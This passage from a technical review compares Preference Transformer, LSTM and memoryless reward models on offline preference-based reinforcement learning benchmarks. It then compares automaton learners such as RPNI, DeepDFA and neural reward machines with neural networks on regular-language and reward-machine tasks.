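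The agents in Kim and colleagues' main experiments had no memory. When the researchers gave them the previous step's learned reward as an extra input, average scores fell from 49.4 to 37.8 in a maze and from 83.7 to 76.9 in tests of walking and hopping. The researchers attribute the drop to a learning algorithm tuned for agents without memory.

### Results on human comparisons

The main experiment covers three benchmarks. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze to a goal. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged hopper or a two-legged walker has to move forward. In the manipulation tasks, a robot arm lifts a cube or puts a can in a bin. The agents learned offline, from recorded behaviour alone. The table gives average scores over eight runs. Scores for the robot arm are success rates, and the rest are on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

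| Dataset | Comparisons | True reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, fixed goals | 100 | 73.9 | 31.1 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| AntMaze medium, varied goals | 100 | 68.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 65.3 |
| AntMaze large, fixed goals | 1,000 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| AntMaze large, varied goals | 1,000 | 44.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Hopper, partly trained agent | 500 | 83.1 | 11.6 | 57.9 | 84.5 |
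| Hopper, half expert data | 100 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 38.6 | 69.0 |
| Walker, partly trained agent | 500 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 |
| Walker, half expert data | 100 | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 |
| Lift, one operator | 100 | 96.8 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Lift, six operators | 500 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| Can, one operator | 100 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| Can, six operators | 500 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 |

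Preference Transformer beat the memoryless reward on ten of the twelve datasets, by a wide margin in AntMaze. The LSTM, which used the skip-connection design from Early and colleagues, also has a memory but beat the memoryless reward on only six. Memory alone therefore can't explain why Preference Transformer did well.

The researchers answered the comparisons themselves, watching pairs of three-second clips picked at random. They report that most datasets took at most ten minutes of human time, including those with 500 comparisons. That would leave at most 1.2 seconds for each pair, so some of the reported times or counts are probably wrong.

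A second experiment replaced the people with a program that added up the benchmark's own reward over each clip and preferred the clip with the higher total, so no preference depended on history. Preference Transformer still averaged 50.0 in AntMaze, against 39.0 for the LSTM and 26.3 for the memoryless reward. Its lead over the memoryless reward was 24 points, compared with 29 points with human answers, so most of the lead may have nothing to do with remembering earlier events. Kim and colleagues suggest that the transformer uses the history to produce a reward that guides the agent better.

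The experiment also suggests that results with simulated teachers, which nearly all the automaton studies used, may not carry over to people. On the locomotion tasks, the memoryless reward's average fell from 79.6 with the simulated teacher to 62.4 with people, and the LSTM's fell from 85.6 to 71.0, while Preference Transformer's rose from 80.1 to 83.7. The simulated teacher sometimes preferred an ant that was nearer the goal but lying on its back, while people did not.

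Another test depends more clearly on memory. Kim and colleagues taught the hopper to do two backflips in a single jump, so the reward had to reflect how many times it had turned. The agent practised in the simulator while people answered 300 comparisons, in three rounds of 100. This was enough for Preference Transformer, with three transformer layers instead of one, but an agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn the double backflip. An automaton could keep this count in a few states if somebody supplied a proposition for a completed turn. However, the demonstration has no success rate and doesn't include the LSTM.

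### Whether the gain held up

Later studies that retrained both models give little support for a general advantage for Preference Transformer. In *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, a memoryless network outperformed it.

A memoryless baseline's results can depend heavily on its output function. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports much worse results on some locomotion tasks when its memoryless reward model lacked an output function that keeps the reward between 0 and 1. The memoryless network of Kim and colleagues had no such function. One possible reason is that comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to every reward, because it changes both scores by the same amount. In the hopper and walker tasks, an episode ends when the robot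 falls, so if the constant makes every reward negative, an agent can score higher by falling early. However, Kim and colleagues rescaled all learned rewards before training their agents, so it is unclear how much this affected their baseline.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest later test in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a drawer, and trained every agent with the same algorithm and settings. They avoided the collection that contains the AntMaze and locomotion datasets because earlier research had shown that agents can score well on it even with incorrect rewards. The results for the walker with half expert data fit this concern, since every reward led to a score between 107 and 111. The table shows average success rates over the eight Meta-World tasks.

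| Reward model | 100 comparisons | 200 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | 34% | 39% |
| Memoryless, with steps weighted by similarity to an expert | 62% | 69% |

Preference Transformer beat the plain memoryless reward on one task with 100 comparisons and on two with 200. Gao and colleagues suggest that the transformer's greater complexity hurt its performance. Doubling the comparisons narrowed the gap from 11 points to about 4, as one would expect if the transformer needs more data. But success on a single task typically varied by ten points or more between runs, and two dataset sizes are too few to show a trend. The study measured how well agents acted, so it also doesn't show how the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons changes with the amount of data.

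The last row of the table helps separate the effect of memory from the effect of weighting. The model in that row computes each step's reward from the current state and action alone, but gives more weight to steps that resemble a step in one expert demonstration. It did far better than both other models. Knowing which steps matter may therefore have been more important on these tasks than remembering the past, although the demonstration also gave this model information that the others lacked.

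Gao and colleagues also trained Preference Transformer on 200 human comparisons for each of two tasks. Success at closing a box was 19%, compared with 1% in the main experiment, and success at sweeping an object into a hole was 39%, compared with 54%. With the same human comparisons, the memoryless model with weighted steps reached 56% and 70%. Another memoryless model, which also trained on artificial comparisons between the expert demonstration and ordinary trajectories, reached 2% and 40%. Both memoryless models could also learn from the demonstration, and Gao and colleagues report no result for the plain memoryless reward on the human comparisons, so their results don't show whether the transformer's memory helped.

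*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reuses the human comparisons that Kim and colleagues collected. Its figures for the memoryless reward and Preference Transformer match the original ones exactly, so they aren't a replication. The new result is for its own method, which uses memoryless rewards. The method assumes each answer has a small chance ε of being wrong, so training aims for a score difference of log((1 − ε)/ε) instead of pushing the scores ever further apart. If ε is 0.05, the target is about 3. The method also discourages the agent from relying on actions that the data don't cover.

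With these changes, memoryless rewards led to an average AntMaze score of 58.7, compared with 49.4 for Preference Transformer on the same comparisons and 58.8 for an agent with the true reward. The method from *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, which averages several memoryless reward models, reached 55.9. These scores show that an agent can do well in AntMaze without a reward model that has memory. They don't establish that the memoryless rewards were more accurate, because the methods also train their agents differently.

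The algorithm that trains the agent can matter more than the reward model. Bai and colleagues list two agents that learned from the true AntMaze reward with different algorithms, and one averaged 58.8 while the other averaged 0.1.

### Whether these preferences need memory

The instructions for the human judges help explain why memoryless rewards can do so well. In AntMaze, Kim and colleagues asked judges to favour robots that headed for the goal quickly and to mark down those that fell or moved the wrong way. Judges looked for distance and steady movement in the hopper and walker, and for the arm they looked first for a firm grasp and then at how far the object had moved. A model can score most of this from the position, speed and posture at each moment and add up the results. Only a few criteria, such as whether the ant has wandered, clearly depend on the past, and a three-second clip contains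 little history.

These benchmarks therefore can't test the value of an automaton's structure. If an automaton did worse than a transformer on the AntMaze comparisons, it would probably be because a few states and propositions describe a robot's position and speed poorly. Equal performance would be weak evidence about the value of memory, because a memoryless model might do just as well.

The tasks of Early and colleagues would make a better test. A program could turn their labels into comparisons by preferring the trajectory with the higher total, and an automaton learner and an LSTM could then train on the same pairs. Both could easily be given propositions for the zones. But which learner does better could depend on the task. At 5% error and 95% confidence, the counting bound gives about 230 random comparisons for the Key task, which has two states, three symbols and two possible rewards,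 and about 24,000 for the Charger task, which has 51 states and 51 possible rewards.

The LSTM showed no such difference. With the same two-number memory and 5,000 labels in both tasks, its error was lower than the memoryless model's by a factor of 20 in the Key task and 62 in the Charger task. An LSTM can easily track a gradually rising charge with two real numbers, while an unrestricted automaton has to learn a separate state for every level. An automaton is most likely to save comparisons when the preference depends on a few distinct events, as in the Key and coffee tasks. It could need more comparisons than a network when the preference depends on a quantity that builds up over time.

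## Automaton learners against neural networks on the same labelled strings

The nearest thing to a direct test comes from research on learning automata from labelled strings. In these studies, a hidden automaton accepts or rejects each string, and an automaton learner and a neural network train on the same strings and labels. The symbols are given, so neither learner has to find the propositions, and neither can gain an advantage by choosing which strings get labelled. Because the researchers know the true automaton, they can test both learners on strings that differ by one symbol, or on strings much longer than any in training.

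### What a label is worth in comparisons

Labels become comparisons if the teacher prefers every accepted string to every rejected one and calls all other pairs ties, as in Rahmani and Fu's proof that finding the smallest automaton is hard. A thousand labelled strings then give 499,500 comparisons, but these contain no more information than the thousand labels and are as redundant as the comparisons among 500 coffee trajectories.

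A comparison gives more information, relative to a label, when both strings are fresh and random. If half of all strings are accepted, half of the pairs are ties. A strict preference reveals both labels, while a tie shows only that they are equal. A comparison therefore gives 1.5 bits on average and a label gives one bit, so about 670 comparisons contain as much information as 1,000 labels.

One wrong label changes all 999 comparisons that involve its string, and the wrong answers are consistent with one another, whereas a person who misjudges a single pair gives only one wrong answer, which other comparisons may contradict. Accuracy is also lower on pairs than on single strings, because a model has to label both strings correctly. A model that labels 94% of strings correctly would get about 88% of random pairs right if its errors are independent.

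### Small automata and short training strings

In *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017) compared RPNI, the state-merging method that Rahmani and Fu later adapted, with LSTMs and simple recurrent networks on six languages over four symbols. Three of the languages forbid certain runs of 2, 4 or 8 adjacent symbols. The other three forbid 2, 4 or 8 symbols from appearing in a certain order, even with other symbols between them, so they resemble preferences about the order of events.

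The training strings had 1 to 25 symbols, and half of them were accepted. The table shows accuracy on strings of 26 to 50 symbols. Each network figure is the best average among six networks (three sizes of each type, ten runs each), which favours the networks because the best one was chosen using the test scores.

| Forbidden pattern | States | RPNI, 1,000 strings | Best network, 1,000 | RPNI, 10,000 | Best network, 10,000 | RPNI, 100,000 | Best network, 100,000 |
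|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 adjacent symbols | 3 | 84.4% | 78.4% | 100% | 77.2% | 100% | 71.8% |
| 4 adjacent symbols | 7 | 81.3% | 91.1% | 97.8% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 8 adjacent symbols | 15 | 96.6% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 symbols in order | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 4 symbols in order | 4 | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 90.2% |
| 8 symbols in order | 8 | 58.7% | 71.9% | 63.4% | 81.1% | 100% | 90.9% |

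RPNI found exactly the right automaton from 10 of the 18 training sets, and in those cases it made no errors on longer strings. By the paper's count, the networks beat RPNI on 9 of the 36 test sets (the printed averages suggest 10), all with 1,000 or 10,000 training strings and none with 100,000.

With clean data from a small automaton, state merging makes no mistakes if the data force the right merges, but otherwise it can do worse than a network, which degrades more gradually. On the hardest language, RPNI reached only 87% accuracy on strings of up to 25 symbols after 10,000 examples. For a learner that finds an eight-state automaton over four symbols consistent with the data, the counting bound is about 1,500 examples at 5% error. The test strings were drawn slightly differently from the training strings, but most of the shortfall probably comes from RPNI's greedy search rather than a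 lack of information.

The networks were not well tuned. Their accuracy on some languages fell as the data grew, which should not happen with proper training. Avcu and colleagues first trained every network for 100 passes through the data, then tried stopping when accuracy on held-out strings was highest. On the language with two forbidden adjacent symbols, stopping early raised the best network's accuracy on long strings from 78% to 99% with 1,000 training strings, compared with 84% for RPNI. With 100,000 strings, it raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, compared with 100% for RPNI.

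### When every training string is long

Six languages are too few to represent the tasks an automaton can describe. *MLRegTest* (van der Poel, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 1,800 languages from 16 classes, with alphabets of 4, 16 or 64 symbols. The smallest automaton for each language has between 2 and 613 states, with a median of 11. Each language has nested training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 strings. Half the strings are accepted, and all are 20 to 29 symbols long.

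There are four kinds of test set, with strings of either 20 to 29 or 31 to 50 symbols that are either random or near misses. A near-miss test pairs each accepted string with a rejected one that differs from it by a single insertion, deletion or substitution. For example, removing the coffee from a successful delivery would produce such a pair.

Van der Poel and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network, a GRU, an LSTM and a transformer on every language and training size, or 21,600 models in all. They chose one group of settings for each type of network after trying 192 combinations on 32 of the languages. Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, then ran three automaton learners on the same benchmark:

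- RPNI tries merges in order of distance from the start of the tree.
- EDSM first tries the merge that the most training strings bear on. It beat the other state-merging algorithms in Abbadingo One, a 1998 competition on learning automata.
- ALERGIA fits one probabilistic automaton to the accepted strings and another to the rejected strings. It labels a new string according to which automaton makes it more likely.

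The first table shows accuracy by training size, averaged over the four kinds of test.

| Learner | 1,000 strings | 10,000 strings | 100,000 strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 84.3% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| LSTM | 72.0% | 85.5% | 90.1% |
| Transformer | 77.9% | 83.0% | 86.7% |
| Simple recurrent network | 73.6% | 79.6% | 83.9% |
| State merging, average of three | 58.5% | 62.4% | 65.5% |

The second shows accuracy by kind of test, averaged over the three training sizes.

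| Learner | Random, familiar lengths | Random, longer | Near misses, familiar lengths | Near misses, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 97.6% | 96.6% | 84.5% | 84.6% |
| LSTM | 94.7% | 91.1% | 74.8% | 71.3% |
| Transformer | 96.1% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 69.0% |
| Simple recurrent network | 94.8% | 85.0% | 71.4% | 66.2% |
| State merging, average of three | 71.8% | 69.6% | 53.9% | 53.4% |

On these data, a GRU trained on 1,000 strings was far more accurate than state merging trained on 100,000, which is the opposite of what the capacity bounds would suggest. The comparison is not exact, because Soubki and Heinz left out the 64-symbol languages after finding an error in their data files. But this omission can explain little of the gap, since the networks averaged 81% even on the four-symbol languages.

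The length of the training strings matters much more. When Soubki and Heinz added fewer than 1,000 shorter strings to the training data, the accuracy of RPNI and EDSM rose by nearly 15 points. The same gain on the averages in the first table would bring state merging roughly level with the simple recurrent network, but still well behind the GRU. They left the effect of shorter strings on the networks to future work, so the networks might have improved too.

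Without short strings, the data are unlikely to be a characteristic sample, which needs different beginnings followed by the same continuation. For example, to detect that a first symbol *a* changes the state, the learner needs some string *w* and the string *aw* with different labels. If *w* has at least 20 symbols from an alphabet of four, there are more than a trillion possibilities, and 100,000 random strings will almost never include such a pair. The learner then merges the two beginnings whether or not they belong together, and if they don't, later merges build on the mistake.

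Records of an agent's behaviour can easily have the same gap. If people compare only complete episodes, or clips of one fixed length, the data may contain no short sequences. REMAP avoids this problem by generating its own sequences, starting with the shortest. Anyone fitting an automaton to a fixed set of comparisons should therefore include short trajectories, which are also quicker to judge.

The near misses are the most relevant test for a reward model that has to respect the order of events. The LSTM, the transformer and the simple recurrent network all scored at least 94% on random strings of familiar length, but only 71% to 76% on near misses of the same length. A reward model could therefore score almost perfectly on random pairs and still fail to detect that a single event, such as the coffee, is missing.

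### What makes a language hard for a network

With four symbols, the counting bound for an automaton rises from about 200 examples for two states to about 320,000 for 613 states. If the number of examples a neural network needs rose equally steeply, the ratio between the two learners' data requirements might be fairly stable from task to task.

Van der Poel and colleagues found that neither the number of states in the smallest automaton nor the size of the syntactic monoid predicts the networks' accuracy well. The monoid's size is the number of different effects that strings can have on the automaton's states. The coffee task without hazards has three states and five such effects if coffee and office never occur together. One is the effect of the string "office", which leaves the automaton in the start state if it is there but moves it from *has coffee* to *delivered*.

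Across all training set sizes, both measures of size had a rank correlation of −0.10 with accuracy, where −1 would mean that accuracy always falls as size rises. With 100,000 training strings, the correlation was about −0.17. It was strongest, at about −0.5, for GRUs trained on 100,000 strings and tested on near misses of familiar length. Size therefore helps predict how accurate a well-trained GRU will be on hard tests, but it is a weak predictor in the other cases.

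The kind of pattern can matter more. On average, all the networks did worst on languages that require counting in cycles, such as parity, even though a two-state automaton can recognise parity. On a parity language with 16 symbols, the GRU reached 99.96% on long near misses after training on 1,000 strings. The transformer reached 81%, and the LSTM and the simple recurrent network did no better than chance. The counting bound for a two-state automaton with 16 symbols is about 530 examples, so an automaton learner would have a large advantage over the LSTM and the simple recurrent network but not much over the GRU. The GRU also had the fewest weights, about 13,000 compared with the transformer's 1.1 million.

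*Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) trained transformers to predict which symbols could come next in three small languages. They learned two of the languages perfectly but reached at most 98.3% on the third, whose automaton can leave a state and later return to it. A classifier could cleanly read the automaton's state from the transformer's internal vectors for the first two languages but not for the third. The coffee machine never returns to a state it has left, so a transformer may be able to learn it well. A preference about whether a door is currently open or shut would require an automaton that does return to earlier states, and could be harder to learn.

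Alphabet size affects networks and automata in opposite directions. The networks' average accuracy rose from 81.2% with four symbols to 85.6% with 64, whereas the counting bound for an automaton with an unrestricted table rises almost in proportion to the alphabet. The languages with larger alphabets also differ in other ways, so the alphabet alone may not explain the networks' improvement. Still, the result does not support the idea that automata become more competitive as designers add symbols.

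### Training an automaton like a network

In these contests, the automaton learner differs from the network both in how it stores memory and in how it searches. *DeepDFA*, which Umili and Capobianco published in 2024, separates the two by training an automaton with gradient descent. (The 2026 hybrid of the same name, which competed with reward machines, is given its automaton, while this version learns one.)

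The model keeps a vector h with one probability for each possible state. It starts with probability 1 on the initial state, and each symbol x updates it by a matrix:

h_t = h_(t−1) T[x_t], with T = softmax(θ/τ).

The probability of acceptance is the final h multiplied by a vector of acceptance probabilities, one for each state. This is a weighted automaton in which every row of every matrix adds up to 1. The trainable weights are θ, and the temperature τ controls how close each row is to putting all its probability on one next state. Suppose the weights for three possible next states are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.1, the first is above 0.999, and the row behaves like an entry in an ordinary transition table.

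Training starts at a temperature of 1 and lowers it by 0.1% after each pass through the data. The temperature is still about 0.82 after the maximum of 200 passes, but Umili and Capobianco report that the soft model and the definite automaton are already equally accurate at around 0.8. They then read off the automaton at a temperature close to zero and remove redundant states with a standard algorithm.

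They compared this method with two main alternatives. DFA-inductor encodes the problem as constraints on true-or-false variables and uses a SAT solver to search for values that satisfy them all. DFA-inductor returns the smallest automaton that agrees with every training label, which is the assumption behind the low bounds for an automaton of unknown size. The other alternative trains LSTMs and GRUs on the labelled strings, picks the one that does best on held-out strings, and then runs L* with that network as the teacher to extract an automaton.

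The first test used the seven Tomita languages, with 315 to 3,423 training strings of up to 30 symbols and test strings of 90 symbols. DeepDFA and the SAT method reached 100% accuracy on every language and found the right number of states. The automata extracted from networks did too, except on language 6, where they averaged 91% accuracy and 171 states instead of the correct three.

Some of these perfect scores are weak evidence. Another baseline scored 100% on language 2 with a one-state automaton, which gives every string the same label, so all 20 test strings must have had the same label. The correct numbers of states are better evidence that DeepDFA and the SAT method found the right automata.

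The second test used randomly generated automata, five for each combination of size and alphabet. Training strings had up to 30 symbols for the automata with 10 and 20 states, and up to 50 symbols for those with 30 states. Test strings were three times as long as the longest training strings. The table shows test accuracy with clean labels and with 1% of the training labels flipped. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

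| States | Symbols | Training strings | DeepDFA, clean | SAT, clean | Extracted, clean | DeepDFA, 1% wrong | SAT, 1% wrong | Extracted, 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3,341 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 93.6% | – | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 4,197 | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 95.1% | – | 92.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 3,435 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | – | 98.9% |
| 20 | 3 | 4,213 | 99.9% | 100% | 69.5% | 96.0% | – | 66.2% |
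| 30 | 2 | 12,805 | 100% | – | 99.9% | 99.6% | – | 98.2% |
| 30 | 3 | 13,557 | 100% | – | 61.7% | 98.7% | – | 60.4% |

On clean data from automata of up to 20 states, exact SAT search is as accurate as any other method, but it slows down as the automata grow. It took 42 seconds on the smallest automata and 857 seconds on those with 20 states and three symbols, while DeepDFA took about 50 seconds on both. SAT search failed at 30 states, but the training sets for those automata also had at least three times as many strings, and longer ones, so the larger automaton was only one of the reasons.

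The rows with 20 or 30 states and three symbols are the best evidence here that an automaton's structure saves data. Umili and Capobianco report that the networks themselves scored close to 100% on the training strings but only about 60% to 70% on held-out strings twice as long, so extraction alone doesn't explain the failure. DeepDFA learned from the same strings, also by gradient descent, and made almost no mistakes on even longer ones. For 20 states and three symbols, the counting bound is about 3,900 examples, close to the 4,213 that DeepDFA received, although the bound doesn't cover longer strings.

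Two features of the experiment favour DeepDFA. The clean results for both DeepDFA and the extracted automata average only the best five of ten runs, which hides any failures. The researchers also tried only a few recurrent architectures, all with one learning rate, and no transformers. They did not vary the number of training strings for a given automaton, so the table can't show how many more strings a network would have needed.

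In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) trained simple recurrent networks on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols for each Tomita language. They labelled every prefix of every string, about 10 million labels per language, and the networks made no mistakes on longer strings. DeepDFA learned the same languages from at most 3,423 labels. But Merrill and Tsilivis didn't try smaller training sets, and the GRU's results on parity suggest that a network may need far fewer labels.

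Merrill and Tsilivis also found that their networks came to resemble automata. They applied state merging to the networks' own labels, and merged two nodes only when the network's internal vectors at both were also nearly the same. This recovered a faithful automaton for all seven languages. It worked better when they kept training a network after it had stopped making mistakes, because its internal vectors then formed fewer distinct groups. This is some evidence that gradient training can favour rules with short descriptions, which the Occam's razor argument depends on.

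Mislabelled data change the ranking more than size does. With 1% of labels wrong, the SAT method ran out of memory on every random automaton and on five of the seven Tomita languages. On the other two, it returned automata with 12 and 10 states instead of 2 and 3, and accuracy fell by about 5 points. An exact method has to fit every label, including the wrong ones, so it adds states.

DeepDFA still reached 100% on all the Tomita languages with 1% of labels wrong, and on language 5 with up to 15% wrong. Like an ordinary network, it minimizes an average loss, so it can leave a few labels unexplained. This tolerance comes from the training method, so it doesn't require giving up explicit states. On the random automata with ten states and two symbols, the automata extracted from networks scored 98.4%, compared with DeepDFA's 93.6%, but they averaged 132 states.

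Umili and Capobianco also added random noise to the input symbols. DeepDFA can take a probability for each symbol instead of a definite symbol, and its accuracy fell more gradually than that of the SAT method, which has to round each input to the nearest symbol. Designers must set a maximum number of states for DeepDFA, but it can be well above the true number. For a target with 20 states, the best results came with a maximum of 70 or more, and the final automaton stayed close to the true size even with a maximum of 120.

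So far, these experiments have trained DeepDFA only on labels. Since its output is a smooth function of its weights, researchers could also train it on comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, as they would a neural network. They could then change the form of the memory while keeping the data, loss and training method the same.

### Sequences with no known automaton

Nearly all these results come from strings that an automaton labelled, so a correct automaton always existed. In the 2016 SPiCe competition, however, seven of the 15 problems used real data, such as English text and protein sequences, and the rest were wholly or partly synthetic. The training sets had about 5,000 to 200,000 sequences (Balle, Eyraud and colleagues, 2016, *Results of the Sequence PredIction ChallengE (SPiCe)*). Balle, Eyraud and colleagues explain in their slides, *Results of the Sequence Prediction Competition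 (SPiCe)* (2016), that they chose a task open to more methods, including neural networks, than the one in PAutomaC, an earlier competition on probabilistic automata.

Contestants had to rank the five most likely next symbols. On real data, each prediction earned 1 point if the true symbol came first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, and so on, and an entry's score was the average over the test set. Ranking symbols is a different task from accepting or rejecting a string, and the scores don't convert into accuracy on comparisons.

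Chihiro Shibata won with 10.4 points out of a possible 15, and the next three teams were within about a point. Shibata's method came first on all the natural-language and software problems and second on both protein problems, but it was among the weaker entries on two problems whose data came from automata. The organizers had used ALERGIA to fit automata to two of the English data sets, then generated new sequences from those automata.

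The results came out before the teams had disclosed their methods, so the ranking alone can't establish that networks beat automata on natural sequences. It does show that success on data from an automaton is a poor predictor of success on the natural data it was based on. When there is no correct automaton to find, state merging also loses its greatest strength, the chance to recover the exact rule and apply it to strings of any length. Some human preferences, such as "coffee before office", have an exact automaton of a few states, but a general sense of which trajectory looks more careful may have none.

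## What remains of the advantage when the propositions must be learned

In the experiments on labelled strings, every learner received clean symbols. Camera images have to be converted into propositions such as "coffee" and "office" before an automaton can read them. The difficulty of this step depends on what the designers start with: exact propositions, detectors that sometimes make mistakes, a long list of candidate propositions of which only a few matter, or only raw observations. Hsiung, Shah, Alinejad and their colleagues all assume exact propositions, as do Rahmani and Fu. Other researchers have worked on the harder cases, but they train on rewards, outcomes or an expert's behaviour instead of preference comparisons.

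### Detectors that make mistakes

An automaton can turn a brief error into a lasting one. If a detector wrongly reports coffee once, the machine moves to *has coffee* and stays there, and the next visit to the office counts as a delivery. Suppose an agent is at a coffee machine in 2% of its steps and the detector is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a report of coffee is true is

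0.02 × 0.99 / (0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.67.

Over 100 steps, such a detector gives at least one false report in about 63% of trajectories.

PROB-IRM, the method that Parać and colleagues tested against a recurrent network, uses these probabilities instead of the reports themselves. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. The learner uses the probabilities to sample sequences in which each proposition is either true or false. It then searches for the reward machine that minimizes the length of its rules plus a penalty for each sampled sequence it gets wrong. The learner may therefore choose a short machine that gets a few sequences wrong over a long one that fits them all. While the agent acts, it tracks the probability of being in each machine state, and the learner builds a new machine when the current one predicts outcomes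 badly. The learner trains on the outcome of each episode, which is always known for certain.

Parać and colleagues tested agents on three office tasks: delivering coffee, collecting coffee and mail in either order before going to the office, and visiting four places in a fixed order. When only the detectors for the first events were noisy, the agents did about as well as agents with a handwritten machine, except on the coffee-and-mail task at the highest noise level, where a detector's report was true only half the time, and on the four-place task at the two highest levels.

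Noise in all three detectors of the coffee task was much harder to handle. When only half of the reports were true, the method did not finish within 24 hours. In practice, about 75% of reports had to be true, which requires a very accurate detector when the event is rare. If an event occurs in 2% of steps, the detector must be right in 99.3% of steps for 75% of its reports to be true. If it were right in 95% of steps, only 28% of its reports would be true.

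The 2026 version extends the method to continuous environments and again matches handwritten machines. Explicit memory can therefore work with imperfect detectors, but rare events require very good ones. The search also takes a lot of computing time.

### Tests chosen from a list or fitted to a map

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, use no separate labelling function. Each transition in their machines carries a test on the raw state, such as "x is at least 5 and below 6, and y is at least 5 and below 6". In one version, the designers supply a list of tests and the learner picks from it. In the other, they supply only a rectangular template, and the learner finds the rectangle's borders.

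Both versions learn from the reward at every step. The learner starts with a one-state machine. When the machine predicts the wrong reward, the learner saves the whole trajectory, and a constraint solver looks for the smallest machine, counted in states, that fits every saved trajectory. In the experiments with templates, the designers also fixed the number of tests per state.

On a 15 × 11 office grid, both versions led to optimal policies for two tasks that required visiting three places in order. The policies were good but not optimal with continuous positions, and in a task where a car must climb one hill, stop in the valley and climb the other. The learned borders were still accurate, and on the first transition of one continuous task they were off by about 0.002 at most.

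The neural baseline, a network that received the last 100 states, did poorly. Krug and Neider note that 100 states should have been enough to cover the tasks, and that longer histories make the network harder to train. They did not test a recurrent network or a transformer, so the result does not show that networks in general need more data.

The counting bound gives an estimate of how many comparisons a learner would need to find such tests from comparisons alone. The office grid contains 7,920 possible rectangles, so fitting one for each of three propositions adds about 540 comparisons at 5% error, compared with 140 for choosing three propositions from 20. Labelling each of the 165 cells separately as coffee, office, hazard or nothing adds about 4,600. All of these are small next to the 670,000 comparisons for three small image detectors. An automaton learner can therefore find its own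 propositions with relatively few extra comparisons when the state consists of a few meaningful numbers. Rectangles don't work for images, though, because no set of limits on the 12,288 individual pixel values of a 64 × 64 colour image would pick out a coffee machine wherever it appears.

### A probabilistic automaton behind a neural network

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, keep the automaton but put a neural network, the grounder, in front of it. The grounder looks at the current observation and gives each symbol a probability. The automaton then updates its state probabilities as DeepDFA does, but weights the possible symbols by their probabilities:

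q_t = Σ_i p_t(i) · q_(t−1) M_i.

Here q_t holds the state probabilities after step t, p_t(i) is the grounder's probability for symbol i, and M_i is the transition matrix for that symbol. Another matrix turns the state probabilities into a probability for each possible reward.

Suppose the grounder gives an agent's first picture in the coffee task an 80% chance of showing a coffee machine and a 20% chance of showing nothing. The automaton is then in *has coffee* with probability 0.8 and in *start* with probability 0.2. If the grounder gives the next picture a 90% chance of showing the office and a 10% chance of showing nothing, the probability of a delivery is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the environment rewarded a delivery, the loss is −ln 0.72, or 0.33, and training raises both the 0.8 and the 0.9. The grounder thus learns what a coffee machine looks like without any labelled pictures.

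In the experiments, the designers supplied the automaton and the five symbols, and the agent had to learn to recognise the symbols. The world was a small grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. In one version the agent received its coordinates, and in the other a 64 × 64 colour image. The eight tasks included visiting two items in order while avoiding a third. The recurrent baseline was an LSTM with two layers of 50 units. Each method trained for 10,000 episodes, with five runs per task.

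Umili and colleagues report learning curves, with a maximum total reward of 100. Their neural reward machine agents came close to agents that had the true symbols from the start, especially with coordinates as input. The LSTM agents usually did much worse and often got stuck, particularly on tasks with something to avoid. But they learned only from the rewards, while the neural reward machine agents also had the finished automaton. The gap shows that knowing the task's structure can make up for not knowing the symbols, but it doesn't measure how much an automaton helps when the learner has to find the structure too.

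The rewards were also unusually informative. The reward for each automaton state depended on the state's distance from the goal, so the reward changed whenever the agent made progress. Umili and colleagues found that rewarding only completion was not very effective. With that reward, the grounder learns nothing from failed episodes, and it learns from a success only that the last picture shows an item that can complete the task.

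### Learning the symbols and the transitions together

*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) drops the assumption of a known automaton. The learner fits the transition and reward matrices by gradient descent, as DeepDFA does, and trains the grounder at the same time on the rewards the agent has collected.

The tasks, environments and LSTM baseline were the same as before. The designers still had to choose the number of symbols, which they set to the true value of 5, and the number of states, which they set to either 5 or 30. The learned automaton generally led to higher rewards than the LSTM, with the widest gap on the avoidance tasks. The results differed little between 5 and 30 states, or between coordinate and image inputs.

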